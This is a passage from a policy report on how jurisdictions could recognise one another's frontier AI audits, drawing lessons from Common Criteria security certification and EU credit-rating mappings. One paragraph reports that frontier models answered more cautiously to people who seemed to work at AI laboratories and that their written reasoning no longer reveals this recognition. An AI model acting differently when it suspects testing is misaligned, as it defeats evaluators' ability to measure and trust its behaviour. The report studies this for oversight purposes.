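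The Illinois clause covers the whole Act but sets stricter conditions. The federal rules must also address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. If Congress passed a law with excellent incident reporting but no audits, a developer could use it to meet its reporting duty in California but none of its duties in Illinois. If Congress added suitable audits, the federal scheme could replace the Illinois audit too, while California would still accept it only for incident reporting.

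Illinois officials would have to decide what "substantially equivalent" means for audits. The federal audits would need to cover risk assessments and incident reporting. The state's own audits check compliance with the section on frameworks, but most of the incident reporting rules are in another section. Because there is no named assurance level to compare, officials would have to judge equivalence from scope, access and methods. If the federal rules no longer meet the conditions, California must revoke a designation and Illinois must update its guidance.

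The existing federal measures probably would not qualify in Illinois. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for government testing of frontier models, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. The White House accord is also voluntary, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who may carry out its assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions.

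SB 813 contains the broadest language on reuse. It directs California's Government Operations Agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, for "consistency, comparability, and reliability". The agency should also accept reports and audits prepared for substantially similar requirements if they also meet the section's requirements. But that section covers the designation of auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and the law doesn't require developers to be audited. The clause will therefore mainly save paperwork for auditors who apply.

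An earlier version of SB 813 came closer to having two levels. It covered audits of compliance with state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final text mentions only audits of controls needed for legal compliance.

Under AB 1405, licensed accountants who follow the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), including its attestation standards, count as meeting the law's requirements on independence and on the content of reports. Other auditors must meet the law's own requirements, which include stating what they did not assess and where they lacked access. Accepting the AICPA's rules saves accountants from following two sets of rules, but it doesn't set a level of assurance, because the AICPA's standards allow both limited and reasonable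 assurance.

In the EU, a developer can rely on the Code of Practice to show that it complies with the AI Act until harmonized European standards are available. The Act also lets the EU authorize foreign bodies to check high-risk AI systems under agreements with their home countries, but this arrangement doesn't cover evaluations of general-purpose models. Governments have long had similar agreements for computer security certificates.

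Some organizations combine schemes instead of converting their results. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, the insurance company that helps to fund AVERI. It pairs SOC 2, an accountants' examination of a company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that involves technical tests of AI agents every quarter. A customer gets both results and doesn't need to convert one to the other's scale, but somebody has to pay for both assessments.

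### The cost of duplication and the supply of auditors

Nobody appears to have measured what duplicated assessments cost frontier AI developers. *A five-step roadmap* argues that standardized evaluations would reduce the cost of operating across borders but gives no figures. An analysis of AB 1405 for the California Legislature quotes an objection that coordinating responsibilities might add costs, also without figures.

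A rough calculation suggests that companies could afford duplicate AAL-1 audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that one audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so if four jurisdictions each required a separate one, a company would pay $1.2 million to $2.4 million. Even the higher figure is less than 0.5% of $500 million, the revenue above which the Illinois audit rule applies. Duplication would be a more serious expense at AAL-3, which costs several million dollars a year. For now the problem is mostly hypothetical, because Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit.

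Qualified people may be harder to find than money. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, say that the Illinois statute "describes a profession that does not exist". In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the wider AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, or roughly £1.9 million per company on average. But the count covers assurance of every kind of AI, and independent firms make up a relatively small part of the market, so it doesn't show how many companies could examine a frontier developer.

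Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors also need access to staff more than to documents, because a million files are as useless as none. Larger teams of specialists would mean more work for auditors like Chiodo. Still, people who understand both model training and auditing are presumably rare. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum predicting that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

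Jurisdictions could ease this shortage most by accepting one another's audit results. Suppose six developers each need audits for four jurisdictions, and one team can complete four audits a year. Separate audits would require 24 audits and occupy six teams full-time. If all four jurisdictions accepted the same audit, two teams could do the work with time to spare. But an error by one team would then mislead all four authorities.

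A shortage of qualified evaluators can also change what a result means. The EU's Code generally calls for independent outside evaluation, but it excuses a developer who searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. Two companies could therefore both follow the Code even if only one had outside testing. Anyone placing their results on a common scale would need to know which company had used the exception.

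### Government institutes testing the same models

Government institutes can supply some of the missing expertise, and they don't depend on developers' fees. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

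In the network's first joint exercise, completed that same month, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to see how comparable their results were. They tested its academic knowledge, whether its answers departed from a supplied text, and its performance in several languages. They reported that small differences in method and in how testers optimized the model could affect the results. More recently, South Korea and Singapore jointly tested whether AI agents leak data, according to *A five-step roadmap*.

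A joint test can separate differences in method from chance better than two independent tests. In a hypothetical example, two institutes give one model the same 200 questions. It answers 140 correctly (70%) in the first institute's test and 124 (62%) in the second's. If each institute had drawn its own questions from a large pool, a gap of at least eight points would appear by chance about 9% of the time, so the institutes might reasonably ignore it.

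When two institutes test a model on the same questions, they can compare the results question by question. Suppose the model succeeds in both tests on 114 questions and fails in both on 50. Of the other 36, it succeeds only in the first institute's test on 26 and only in the second's on 10. If the two methods were equally effective, the model would be equally likely to succeed in either institute's test on each of those 36 questions, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The institutes would therefore have good reason to suspect that their methods caused the difference. They could read the transcripts of those 36 questions to find the cause, perhaps a different prompt or a stricter grader.

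After a 2025 meeting in San Diego, the network listed points its members agree on. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and include estimates of uncertainty. They should check their results for problems, for example by analysing transcripts, and consider how a model behaves in different languages and cultures. They should also report each evaluation separately, which would make it easier to see what went into any combined grade.

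Two institutes could follow all of this advice and still get different scores, because the members agree that a tester may aim for either a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, depending on the purpose of the test. The two kinds of test would elicit performance differently, so putting their scores on one scale would require a study of how the two conditions relate.

Other disagreements affect a common scale more directly. Participants in San Diego did not agree on how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be. If templates vary too much, reports will again lack key settings. Participants also did not settle which evaluation methods to prioritize, how much to publish about tests of dangerous abilities, or whether every evaluation needs a risk model, which explains how the thing being measured could lead to harm. The network's members agree that someone should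 test whole AI systems, but the network has no settled method for doing so.

Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, told Krywko that frontier models behaved differently on the same tasks depending on who seemed to be talking to them. Their answers tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI laboratories. The effects were small on average, but a government tester and an ordinary user could still see slightly different behaviour from the same model. Testers may not notice, because Steinhardt says the written reasoning of newer models no longer shows when they have recognized someone.

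A government institute's findings can be useful under several laws, but they don't settle compliance with any of them. The company in the example could describe a government test in its California model report, which has to state how far outside evaluators took part. An Illinois auditor could use the same test as evidence about the company's risk assessments, but would still have to check the company's compliance with the framework rules. Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois Act gives special weight to a government institute's conclusion.

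### Will competition make auditors better or more lenient?

Private auditors will probably do much of the work that institutes can't, and policy analysts disagree about whether they should compete for clients. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, wants governments to set safety outcomes and license several independent verification organizations to check whether developers achieve them. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic made a similar proposal in 2023. Supporters expect competing organizations to develop better ways of measuring safety much faster than a government could write them into rules. Developers who opted in would get partial protection from some lawsuits.

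These supporters have their own interests. Clark co-founded a company that IVOs would assess, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, competition would reward IVOs for meeting the government's minimum rules as quickly and cheaply as possible. Scholl's main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked the rating it expected could go to a more lenient agency. Agencies that refused to accommodate banks would have lost business at once, while any penalty for bad ratings was years away.

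Customers won't necessarily correct this. A building's buyer wants strict fire inspections because their own property might burn. Scholl suspects that some AI buyers would see light oversight as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features, since other people would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe. This is probably the main weakness of the case for competition, because a market rewards accurate audits only if the people choosing between products care about accuracy.

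Developers can also exploit honest disagreement between auditors. Suppose a company's safeguards are weak enough that any one auditor has only a 20% chance of approving them. If the company can consult five auditors privately and their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one approves is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

The Illinois law requires a developer to publish an audit report soon after receiving it, but it has no explicit rule for audits that the developer ends before the auditor has written a report. If developers had to register every audit in advance and disclose any that ended early, it would be much easier to see when they were shopping for a favorable auditor.

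A common scale could make Scholl's problem worse. If a strict auditor and a lenient one both award "AAL-2", customers have no visible reason to pay for the strict one, and the auditors will compete on speed and price. The shared label would also make the weaker audit look official. These risks would be especially high if the level were published without the methods.

The scale could instead expose lenient auditors if an overseer specified the minimum work for each level and repeated a sample of audits. The repeat audits would show whose AAL-2 findings often failed to hold. Penalties would also have to be large enough to deter leniency. Scholl notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined $745,000. If a lenient auditor had a one in ten chance of such a fine, the expected cost would be $74,500, about a quarter of the lowest estimated fee for one AAL-1 audit.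 Losing the right to work would be a stronger deterrent. Under AB 1405, California can remove an auditor from its registry, although the auditor first gets a chance to correct or contest the problem.

SB 813 as enacted offers developers less than Freedman's plan does. It does not protect them from lawsuits, and a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. Developers therefore gain less from an easy approval, but they also have less reason to hire an IVO.

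Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve methods. An overseer might keep some of that competition by giving more assignments to auditors who perform better. For example, it could have companies plant a few faults in their records and systems, then give a larger share of future audits to the teams that find the most. Auditors would compete to detect problems, since pleasing a client would no longer bring them work. They would still have little incentive to look for kinds of failure that nobody had thought to plant.

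## Common Criteria: joining national computer security ratings

Governments have already merged rival rating schemes for the security of computer products such as operating systems and firewalls. By the early 1990s, several governments had written their own criteria, so a company might need several evaluations to sell them the same product. They combined these criteria in an international standard, the Common Criteria, and agreed to accept one another's certificates. Vendors choose and pay the private laboratories that do most of the testing, so the scheme also offers some evidence on whether competition makes evaluators lenient.

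### Three scales and a table

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed the oldest of the three scales, known as the Orange Book, in the early 1980s. Its classes run from D (minimal protection) to A1 (verified design). France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom then wrote the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which the European Commission published in 1991, with assurance levels from E0 to E6. Canada also had its own criteria. Seven agencies from six countries drew on all of these to write the Common Criteria, releasing version 1.0 for comment in January 1996 and version 2.0 in 1998.

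The new standard has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). In an introductory booklet, *Common Criteria*, the agencies explain that they designed the levels to preserve the results of evaluations under the older schemes. They also give a table for comparing the scales:

| Common Criteria | Orange Book | ITSEC |
|---|---|---|
| **EAL0** | D: minimal protection | E0 |
| **EAL1** | No equivalent | No equivalent |
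| **EAL2** | C1: discretionary security protection | E1 |
| **EAL3** | C2: controlled access protection | E2 |
| **EAL4** | B1: labeled security protection | E3 |
| **EAL5** | B2: structured protection | E4 |
| **EAL6** | B3: security domains | E5 |
| **EAL7** | A1: verified design | E6 |

The agencies caution that they are not claiming exact equivalence, because the levels "do not derive assurance in exactly the same manner". The levels have no score distributions to match, so the table is closest to judgmental moderation, the weakest form of linking in school testing.

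The Orange Book column is especially hard to convert because each class combines security functions with a depth of examination. To earn C2, an operating system had to control which users could open which files and log what they did, and evaluators had to examine it to a set depth. B1 also required the system to attach labels such as "secret" to data and restrict access accordingly, so a product without labels could not reach B1 however thoroughly evaluators examined it.

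ITSEC and the Common Criteria separate security functions from assurance. An ITSEC certificate could give one class for functions and another for assurance. *Evaluating Systems*, a set of slides for a computer security textbook, gives the example FC2-E3. Under the Common Criteria, buyers can likewise choose the functions they need and pick an evaluation assurance level (EAL) independently.

The table therefore works better for converting old ratings to Common Criteria levels than for the reverse. A C2 operating system converts roughly to "EAL3, with the C2 functions". But an EAL3 product might be a network device that has no user files to protect, so it could not be rated C2. To address this, the agencies prepared protection profiles, which are reusable sets of requirements for one type of product, to reproduce the old C2 and B1 ratings. A buyer who asked for EAL3 plus the C2 profile would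 get something close to the old C2 class.

### What an EAL certifies

A vendor first writes a security target, a document that describes the product's security functions, its intended environment and the EAL the vendor wants. A laboratory then checks the product against that document. The summary below draws on the agencies' booklet and on *Information Assurance* (2006), a review of the American scheme by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

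| Level | Official name | What the level involves |
|---|---|---|
| **EAL1** | Functionally tested | Evaluators test the product against its specification to catch obvious errors |
| **EAL2** | Structurally tested | Low to moderate assurance, with little extra work for the developer |
| **EAL3** | Methodically tested and checked | Evaluators confirm some of the vendor's test results and look for evidence that the vendor searched for obvious vulnerabilities |
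| **EAL4** | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Evaluators search for obvious vulnerabilities themselves |
| **EAL5** | Semiformally designed and tested | The product must resist attackers of moderate ability |
| **EAL6** | Semiformally verified design and tested | The product must resist attackers of high ability |
| **EAL7** | Formally verified design and tested | Evaluators independently confirm all of the vendor's test results |

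Vendors can generally bring an existing product up to EAL4. Above that level, they have to design the product with the evaluation in mind, and most products are too complex for the formal analysis that EAL7 requires.

An EAL4 certificate means that the product met the claims in its security target, which may be modest, when checked at that level. According to GAO, the US committee that sets policy for national security systems cautions that being on the list of validated products does not by itself make a product secure.

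Microsoft's Windows 2000, a well-known example, earned EAL4 in 2002 against the Controlled Access Protection Profile, the successor to C2. GAO describes that profile as covering "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach a system, so it did not cover determined attackers. The encyclopedia article *IEC 15408* notes that Microsoft kept issuing security patches for certified versions of Windows. Certified versions could still need patches because a vendor could restrict the evaluation to certain features and make favourable assumptions about the environment.

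A vendor could also narrow the target during the evaluation by removing a feature in which the laboratory had found a flaw, and had to fix flaws only in what remained. For example, if the laboratory found a flaw in a firewall's remote administration, the vendor could drop remote administration from the target, get the certificate and sell the firewall with the feature still in it. A customer who judged the whole firewall by its certificate would be making the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues describe for AI audits.

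The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which NSA manages, runs the American scheme and was still tightening its rules on this in 2025. That February, NIAP began to require that protection profiles include a product's core functionality, defined as the primary purpose for which the vendor markets it, according to *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, an explanation by the testing laboratory atsec.

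### Accepting certificates from abroad

In October 1998, the United States, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom agreed to accept one another's certificates from EAL1 to EAL4. Thirteen countries took part in the May 2000 version, known as the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). The *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000) was meant to let governments buy a certified product "without the need for further evaluation". If an EAL4 evaluation cost $500,000, a vendor selling in five countries would pay $500,000 for one evaluation instead of $2.5 million for five.

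The participants acknowledged that even carefully written criteria can't cover every case, and that evaluators would have to use expert judgement. They therefore had to trust one another's certification bodies, the organizations that oversee the laboratories and issue certificates. A new body needed the unanimous consent of the existing participants, who would first observe it in a "shadow" certification. Other members would then reassess it at least every five years. Countries without an evaluation scheme could join as consumers of certificates, and by February 2006, 9 of the 22 members issued their own.

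The recognition arrangement was not legally binding. Governments could refuse to accept a certificate for a product that would protect classified information, and a participant that could not settle a disagreement could stop recognizing the certificates concerned. The arrangement also left the highest assurance levels to national schemes. In the United States, NSA had to do any testing above EAL4 itself.

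The general ceiling later fell from EAL4 to EAL2. At a September 2012 meeting in Paris, the arrangement's management committee decided to build recognition around collaborative protection profiles, which governments, vendors and laboratories would write together for each type of product. According to CCRA (2012), every nation supported the profiles, but two objected to limiting other certificates to EAL2. The new arrangement was ratified on September 8, 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's information security agency. Members still recognize certificates issued under the old rules before that date.

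The committee's *Vision Statement* gave two main reasons. The committee wanted to raise the general security of commercial products without seriously affecting their price or delaying them, and it wanted comparable and reproducible results. Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology* reports that American officials believed two laboratories could evaluate the same product and reach vastly different results, depending on what they decided to measure. NIAP's director, Janine Pedersen, called the EALs a "one-size-fits-all" approach that had become more of a paperwork exercise than a test of the product.

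*Programming the Evaluation Robot* (atsec, 2012) attributes the same change to a failure of trust, saying that some nations had apparently concluded that they could not rely on others' certificates at the levels they used to accept. The two explanations fit together. If evaluators have to use more judgement at higher levels, differences between laboratories will matter most there, and a foreign EAL4 certificate will be the first to lose its value.

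The laboratory had a commercial interest in the higher levels, but its concern about cost was reasonable. atsec (2012) pointed out that vendors can spread the cost of a recognized evaluation across the world market, while a customer who demands an unrecognized one must pay all of it. If ten government buyers shared the cost of a $500,000 evaluation, each would pay $50,000. A single government that still insisted on EAL4 would pay the full $500,000.

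Almost two years after NIAP stopped issuing certificates at EALs, Pedersen still regularly saw American agencies ask for a particular EAL in their requests for bids. She warned that an agency that did so was setting itself up for failure or for an old product.

### Time, cost and competing laboratories

The most useful cost figures come from Jean Schaffer, who directed NIAP in 2004 and cited feedback from its laboratories. *NIAP chief touts Common Criteria* (Yasin, 2004) reported that an EAL2 evaluation cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months, while an EAL4 evaluation cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. Without adjusting for inflation, the EAL4 cost is close to the current estimate for an AAL-1 audit.

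Those times probably leave out much of the preparation. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to write the required documents before testing could begin. Vendors counted from the day they decided to seek a certificate and laboratories from the signing of the contract, so they could report quite different durations for the same evaluation.

A rough calculation suggests that long evaluations were common. In February 2006, 142 products were in evaluation, and five to seven new ones entered each month. Even at seven a month, 142 products would take about 20 months to enter, so if the rate had been steady, some of them must have been in evaluation for at least that long.

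Vendors had often released a newer version of a product by the time its certificate arrived. Of the 18 agencies in the survey that had bought evaluated products, 10 said the listed versions were not the most current. Daniel Kent, an engineering director at the network equipment maker Cisco, told FCW (2006) that products could be obsolete before anyone approved them.

It is harder to establish whether the evaluations made products safer. Schaffer said that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of products and added or extended security features in about 40%. She also said that every product evaluated so far had passed. Shostack (2004), a critic, argued that this was because vendors can keep trying in secret, and only the final report becomes public. Vendors may have fixed the problems between attempts, so a 100% pass rate doesn't prove that the laboratories were lenient. But buyers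 could not tell a product that passed easily from one that needed several attempts.

NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly all products, with an average of two to three fixes per product. That share is much higher than Schaffer's 30%, perhaps because it includes flaws that an attacker could not have used. GAO concluded that NIAP had not measured its effectiveness. The laboratories had data on flaws and fixes, but their nondisclosure agreements with vendors made the data difficult to collect.

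The vendor could choose any of ten accredited laboratories and negotiate the price. *How Certification Systems Fail*, by Murdoch, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson and a colleague, describes the resulting conflict of interest. Vendors will want a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. The government body that issues the certificate is supposed to prevent this, because it can revoke the licence of a laboratory with poor standards. Murdoch and his co-authors knew of no case in which a government body had done so, and laboratories that kept high standards complained of losing business.

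This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. A laboratory that loses clients has a reason to blame its competitors' standards, and perhaps no laboratory has deserved to lose its licence. Still, a penalty that nobody has seen applied is a weak deterrent. Anderson and Fuloria warn in *Certification and evaluation* that certification can easily become "security theatre" that reassures customers or regulators without making anything safer.

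Competition between vendors also kept evaluation levels low. In *The Common Criteria*, a column about a study by Richard Smith, Jackson (2007) advised that vendors probably wouldn't want a higher EAL than their competitors had. Each extra level cost more, and buyers who only needed a certificate had no reason to pay for a higher one.

### The case for the scheme, and what the EU kept

Many users of the scheme valued it. In GAO's survey, 15 of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products reported benefits, and 11 said that having such products available helped them decide what to buy. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said that evaluations had improved how they developed their products. Even Jonathan Shapiro, a prominent critic at Johns Hopkins University, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that "the scheme itself is sound", though he did not think it was cost-effective.

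Cisco, a vendor, wanted reforms but argued that without a common scheme, a patchwork of national requirements would make developing products more uncertain and expensive. Governments seem to agree that a common scheme is worth keeping. NIAP (2023) counted 31 nations in the arrangement, and Cyprus joined in August 2025.

The Common Criteria may have worked best for hardware. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says they have been particularly effective for two decades in certifying chips and smartcards, including those in passports and bank cards. A chip suits this kind of evaluation because it has a narrow purpose and its circuits don't change after manufacture.

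ENISA drew on this experience when it prepared the EU's current scheme, EUCC, which is voluntary and also certifies products against the Common Criteria. The regulation, in the version on EUR-Lex (2025), keeps security targets, protection profiles and licensed evaluation facilities. EUCC has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", instead of seven EALs. A product's level depends on AVA_VAN, the part of the Common Criteria that grades how thoroughly evaluators look for exploitable weaknesses. Grades 1 and 2 count as substantial, and grades 3 to 5 as high.

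Readers can convert an EAL to one of the new levels using the AVA_VAN grade it includes. EAL2 and EAL3 include grade 2, so they correspond to substantial, while EAL4 includes grade 3 and corresponds to high. The conversion loses detail, because EAL4 and EAL7 both become "high". It can also give the wrong level if the reader looks only at the EAL, because vendors may add stricter requirements to a package. For example, an EAL2 product with a grade 3 vulnerability analysis would count as high rather than substantial. The EALs still exist elsewhere, and ISO (2022) publishes them as ready-made packages of requirements.

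EUCC also puts more weight on what happens after the evaluation. A certificate lasts up to five years, during which the vendor must monitor the product and manage any vulnerabilities. Bodies that issue certificates at the high level, whether public or private, need a special authorization and undergo peer assessment every five years.

### What carries over to AI audits

AI auditors could adopt the security target almost unchanged. An entry such as "AAL-2" would always come with the claim examined, the systems covered and the attackers considered. Auditors would also need a rule like NIAP's on core functionality, or a developer could obtain a high level for a claim about its least important product. The report should also list any claim the developer dropped during the audit.

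Authorities that want to accept one another's AI audits could copy the Common Criteria's shadow certifications and regular peer assessments. They should probably start with the lower assurance levels and with detailed profiles for particular risks, such as safeguards against biological misuse. The Common Criteria countries began by recognising general levels up to EAL4, but had to scale back when laboratories' results proved hard to compare. AI auditors have less shared practice than those laboratories had, and an AAL-3 audit would require at least as much judgement as an EAL4 evaluation.

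The treatment of new versions is much harder to copy. A Common Criteria certificate applies to a particular version of a product, and a ministry can install that version and decline the updates. NIAP let vendors choose between a full re-evaluation of a new version and a check of only the changes. The second option is practical when engineers can trace what a change affects. GAO noted that if a small number of modules perform a product's security functions, evaluators may be able to examine less of the product. A language model has no comparable modules, and further training for one purpose can alter its behaviour in unrelated areas.

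Most customers also cannot keep the certified version of a model. They use it through the developer's servers, so the developer can change its filters or standing instructions overnight and eventually withdraw it. An evaluation that took as long as an EAL4 evaluation did in 2004 might end after the model had been withdrawn. Models with public weights are more like the certified smartcard, because a customer can store an exact copy, but the customer would also have to keep the software around it unchanged.

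Even where a ministry can freeze a product at the version the laboratory examined, refusing a security patch leaves open the hole that the patch would have closed. This problem may be worse for AI models, because people keep finding new jailbreaks and a developer may need to change its safeguards within hours. A certificate for such a service would have to cover how the developer makes and tests those changes, as well as the version running during the audit.

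## Credit ratings: mapping by observed default rates

A credit rating agency grades how likely a company or government is to repay its debts. Since anyone can later count the borrowers that defaulted, regulators can align rating scales better than the governments behind the Common Criteria could align theirs. Those governments relied on judgement because they had no count of how often products at each level failed.

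In the EU, these grades help determine how much capital a bank must hold. Under the simpler of the two permitted methods, a bank assigns each rated loan to one of six credit quality steps, where step 1 is the safest. A company loan on step 1 counts for 20% of its value, and one on step 4 counts for 100%. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, a €1 million company loan therefore requires €16,000 of capital on step 1 and €80,000 on step 4.

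Regulators need a mapping because agencies use the same letters differently. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1872* (2024) contains the current tables, which cover 25 rating providers. A CCC from S&P, one of the three dominant agencies, maps to step 6, but a CCC from the smaller ICAP CRIF maps to step 5.

### From defaults to steps

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/1799*, supervisors take all the companies that held a particular grade from one agency on January 1 or July 1, then count how many defaulted within three years. Defaults include bankruptcies, missed payments, debt exchanges that leave lenders worse off, and cases where a regulator steps in because of a company's finances. The count leaves out governments, which rarely default, and ratings of individual bonds, which would give extra weight to companies that issue many.

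Supervisors then average at least 20 of these half-yearly groups, including a recession:

$$\text{long-run default rate} = \frac{\sum_t D_t}{\sum_t N_t}$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of companies in group $t$ and $D_t$ is the number that defaulted. The step depends on which range this rate falls in.

| Step | Reference rate | Long-run range | Monitoring level | Trigger level | S&P grade and long-run rate |
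|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.10% | 0 to 0.16% | 0.80% | 1.20% | AAA, AA (too few ratings) |
| **2** | 0.25% | 0.17 to 0.54% | 1.00% | 1.30% | A (0.2%) |
| **3** | 1.00% | 0.55 to 2.39% | 2.40% | 3.00% | BBB (0.8%) |
| **4** | 7.50% | 2.40 to 10.99% | 11.00% | 12.40% | BB (3.4%) |
| **5** | 20.00% | 11.00 to 26.49% | 28.60% | 35.00% | B (12.9%) |
| **6** | 34.00% | 26.50 to 100% | None | None | CCC and below |

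The Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, published the reference rates for steps 1 to 5 as 20-year averages matched to the grades of S&P and Moody's. The scale was therefore built around the largest agencies, and the EU added ranges to accommodate the others.

The EU's banking, insurance and markets supervisors, known together as the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), do the counting. The ESAs' *Amended Draft Mapping of S&P Global Ratings Europe credit assessments* (2021) covers 38 half-yearly groups, from January 2000 to July 2018. For the BBB grade, the groups add up to 424 defaults among 56,168 entries:

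$$\frac{424}{56{,}168} \approx 0.75\%$$

The ESAs round this to 0.8%, which puts BBB on step 3. Fewer than 424 separate companies defaulted, because the same company can appear in up to six overlapping groups before it defaults.

Default rates vary widely between groups. Taken alone, the July 2000 group would put BBB at step 4, because 53 of its 1,553 companies (3.4%) defaulted, while the January 2012 group would put it at step 1, because none of its roughly 1,550 companies did. Supervisors still check recent groups against the monitoring and trigger levels, because two years above either level could be a sign that the agency has relaxed its standards. S&P's BBB exceeded its trigger level only in the July 2000 and January 2001 groups.

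Cut scores remain a problem even when default rates are averaged over a long period. S&P's A grade had 104 defaults among about 59,980 entries, a rate of 0.173%, which is barely inside the range for step 2. Nine fewer defaults would have put it in the range for step 1. Two companies could account for all nine, yet the official table lists the step without a margin of error.

Finally, supervisors consider qualitative factors, such as how the agency defines default, how far ahead it looks and how it describes each grade. These matter most when defaults are scarce. For the groups from 2006 to 2010, the ESAs counted 6 defaults among about 945 AAA entries and 14 among about 6,600 AA entries, which pointed to step 2 for both grades. They kept both on step 1 because later groups had no defaults and the grades' descriptions fit that step. This is defensible, since the 6 AAA defaults could be two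 companies counted repeatedly. But judgement helped to decide the steps for the safest grades, and the contrary evidence came from the years around a financial crisis.

Three-year default rates don't suit short-term ratings, so the ESAs instead use S&P's table linking its short-term and long-term grades. The short-term grade A-2 corresponds equally often to long-term grades on steps 2 and 3, so the ESAs chose the stricter step 3.

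### Agencies with few defaults

Supervisors use the inverse of the reference rate as a guide to whether a grade has enough ratings, which gives about 1,000 companies for step 1 and 100 for step 3. Many small agencies have too few, so the ESAs combine each agency's own estimate of its default rate with the defaults they can observe.

GBB, a German agency that rates banks and smaller companies, had only about 80 rated companies in its January 2021 group. In their *Amended Mapping of GBB credit assessments under the Standardised Approach* (2023), the ESAs start from the step that the same letter would have on the international scale, then check whether the agency has enough ratings for the number of defaults. GBB's BBB grade had four defaults, so it needed at least 52 entries to stay on step 3, and it had about 514.

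When a grade has no defaults, the required minimum is zero. GBB's AAA and AA grades kept step 1 with no defaults in about 110 entries combined, which is weak evidence. If 110 unrelated companies each had a 1% chance of default, the reference rate for step 3, there would still be no defaults about a third of the time. GBB's entries are even less informative because they include the same companies many times.

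Judgement can also lead to a stricter result. GBB's BB grade had a rough default rate in the range for step 3, but the ESAs put it on step 4 because of the grade's description and international equivalent. New data can change a grade's step as well. An earlier ESA report put GBB's A grade on step 3, but the grade is now on step 2. Its only defaults were in groups from 2007 and 2008.

The ESAs' original draft rules would have applied a more conservative mapping after three years to any agency that still had too few ratings. The Commission objected that this would keep new agencies out of a market in which three firms together held a share of about 90%. The ESAs refused to change their draft, so the Commission adopted its own version. The ESAs' *Draft implementing technical standards amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/1799* (2023) describes the lenient treatment of agencies with few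 ratings as "indefinitely extended" and warns that an agency could exploit it by giving more generous ratings than its steps imply. Banks that used those ratings would hold too little capital.

### Why this is stronger than comparing definitions

GBB describes its BBB as "good financial standing", while the regulation associates step 3 with an "adequate capacity" to pay. Readers could argue indefinitely about whether those phrases match, just as they could about Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High. For credit ratings, they can check default rates instead. Regulators can also use default rates to align the scales of two agencies that have never rated the same company.

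Agencies have little control over whether a borrower pays. A downgrade can make borrowing more expensive and push a weak company closer to default, but a high rating can't make a bankrupt company solvent. The regulation covers two other ways an agency could try to improve its record. A default still counts against an agency that withdraws its rating just before the company fails, and supervisors adjust the default rate of an agency that defines default unusually narrowly.

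Regulators can also recheck the mapping without redefining the scale. According to the European Banking Authority's *Overview of the ECAIs' mapping under the Standardised Approach*, the Commission has amended the rules four times. In the 2023 review, the ESAs changed the steps of some grades at four agencies but used the same benchmarks as in 2016. The 2024 amendment replaced only the mapping tables. An agency can therefore revise its methods while step 3 still represents the same range of default rates.

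Mapping by default rates aligns the average risk of two grades, so two agencies could both have a BBB default rate of 0.8% and still disagree about most individual companies. It is also slow. If an agency relaxed its standards today, supervisors would need three years to see all the resulting defaults in the first group, and the long-run average would take longer to change.

### Why structured-product ratings failed

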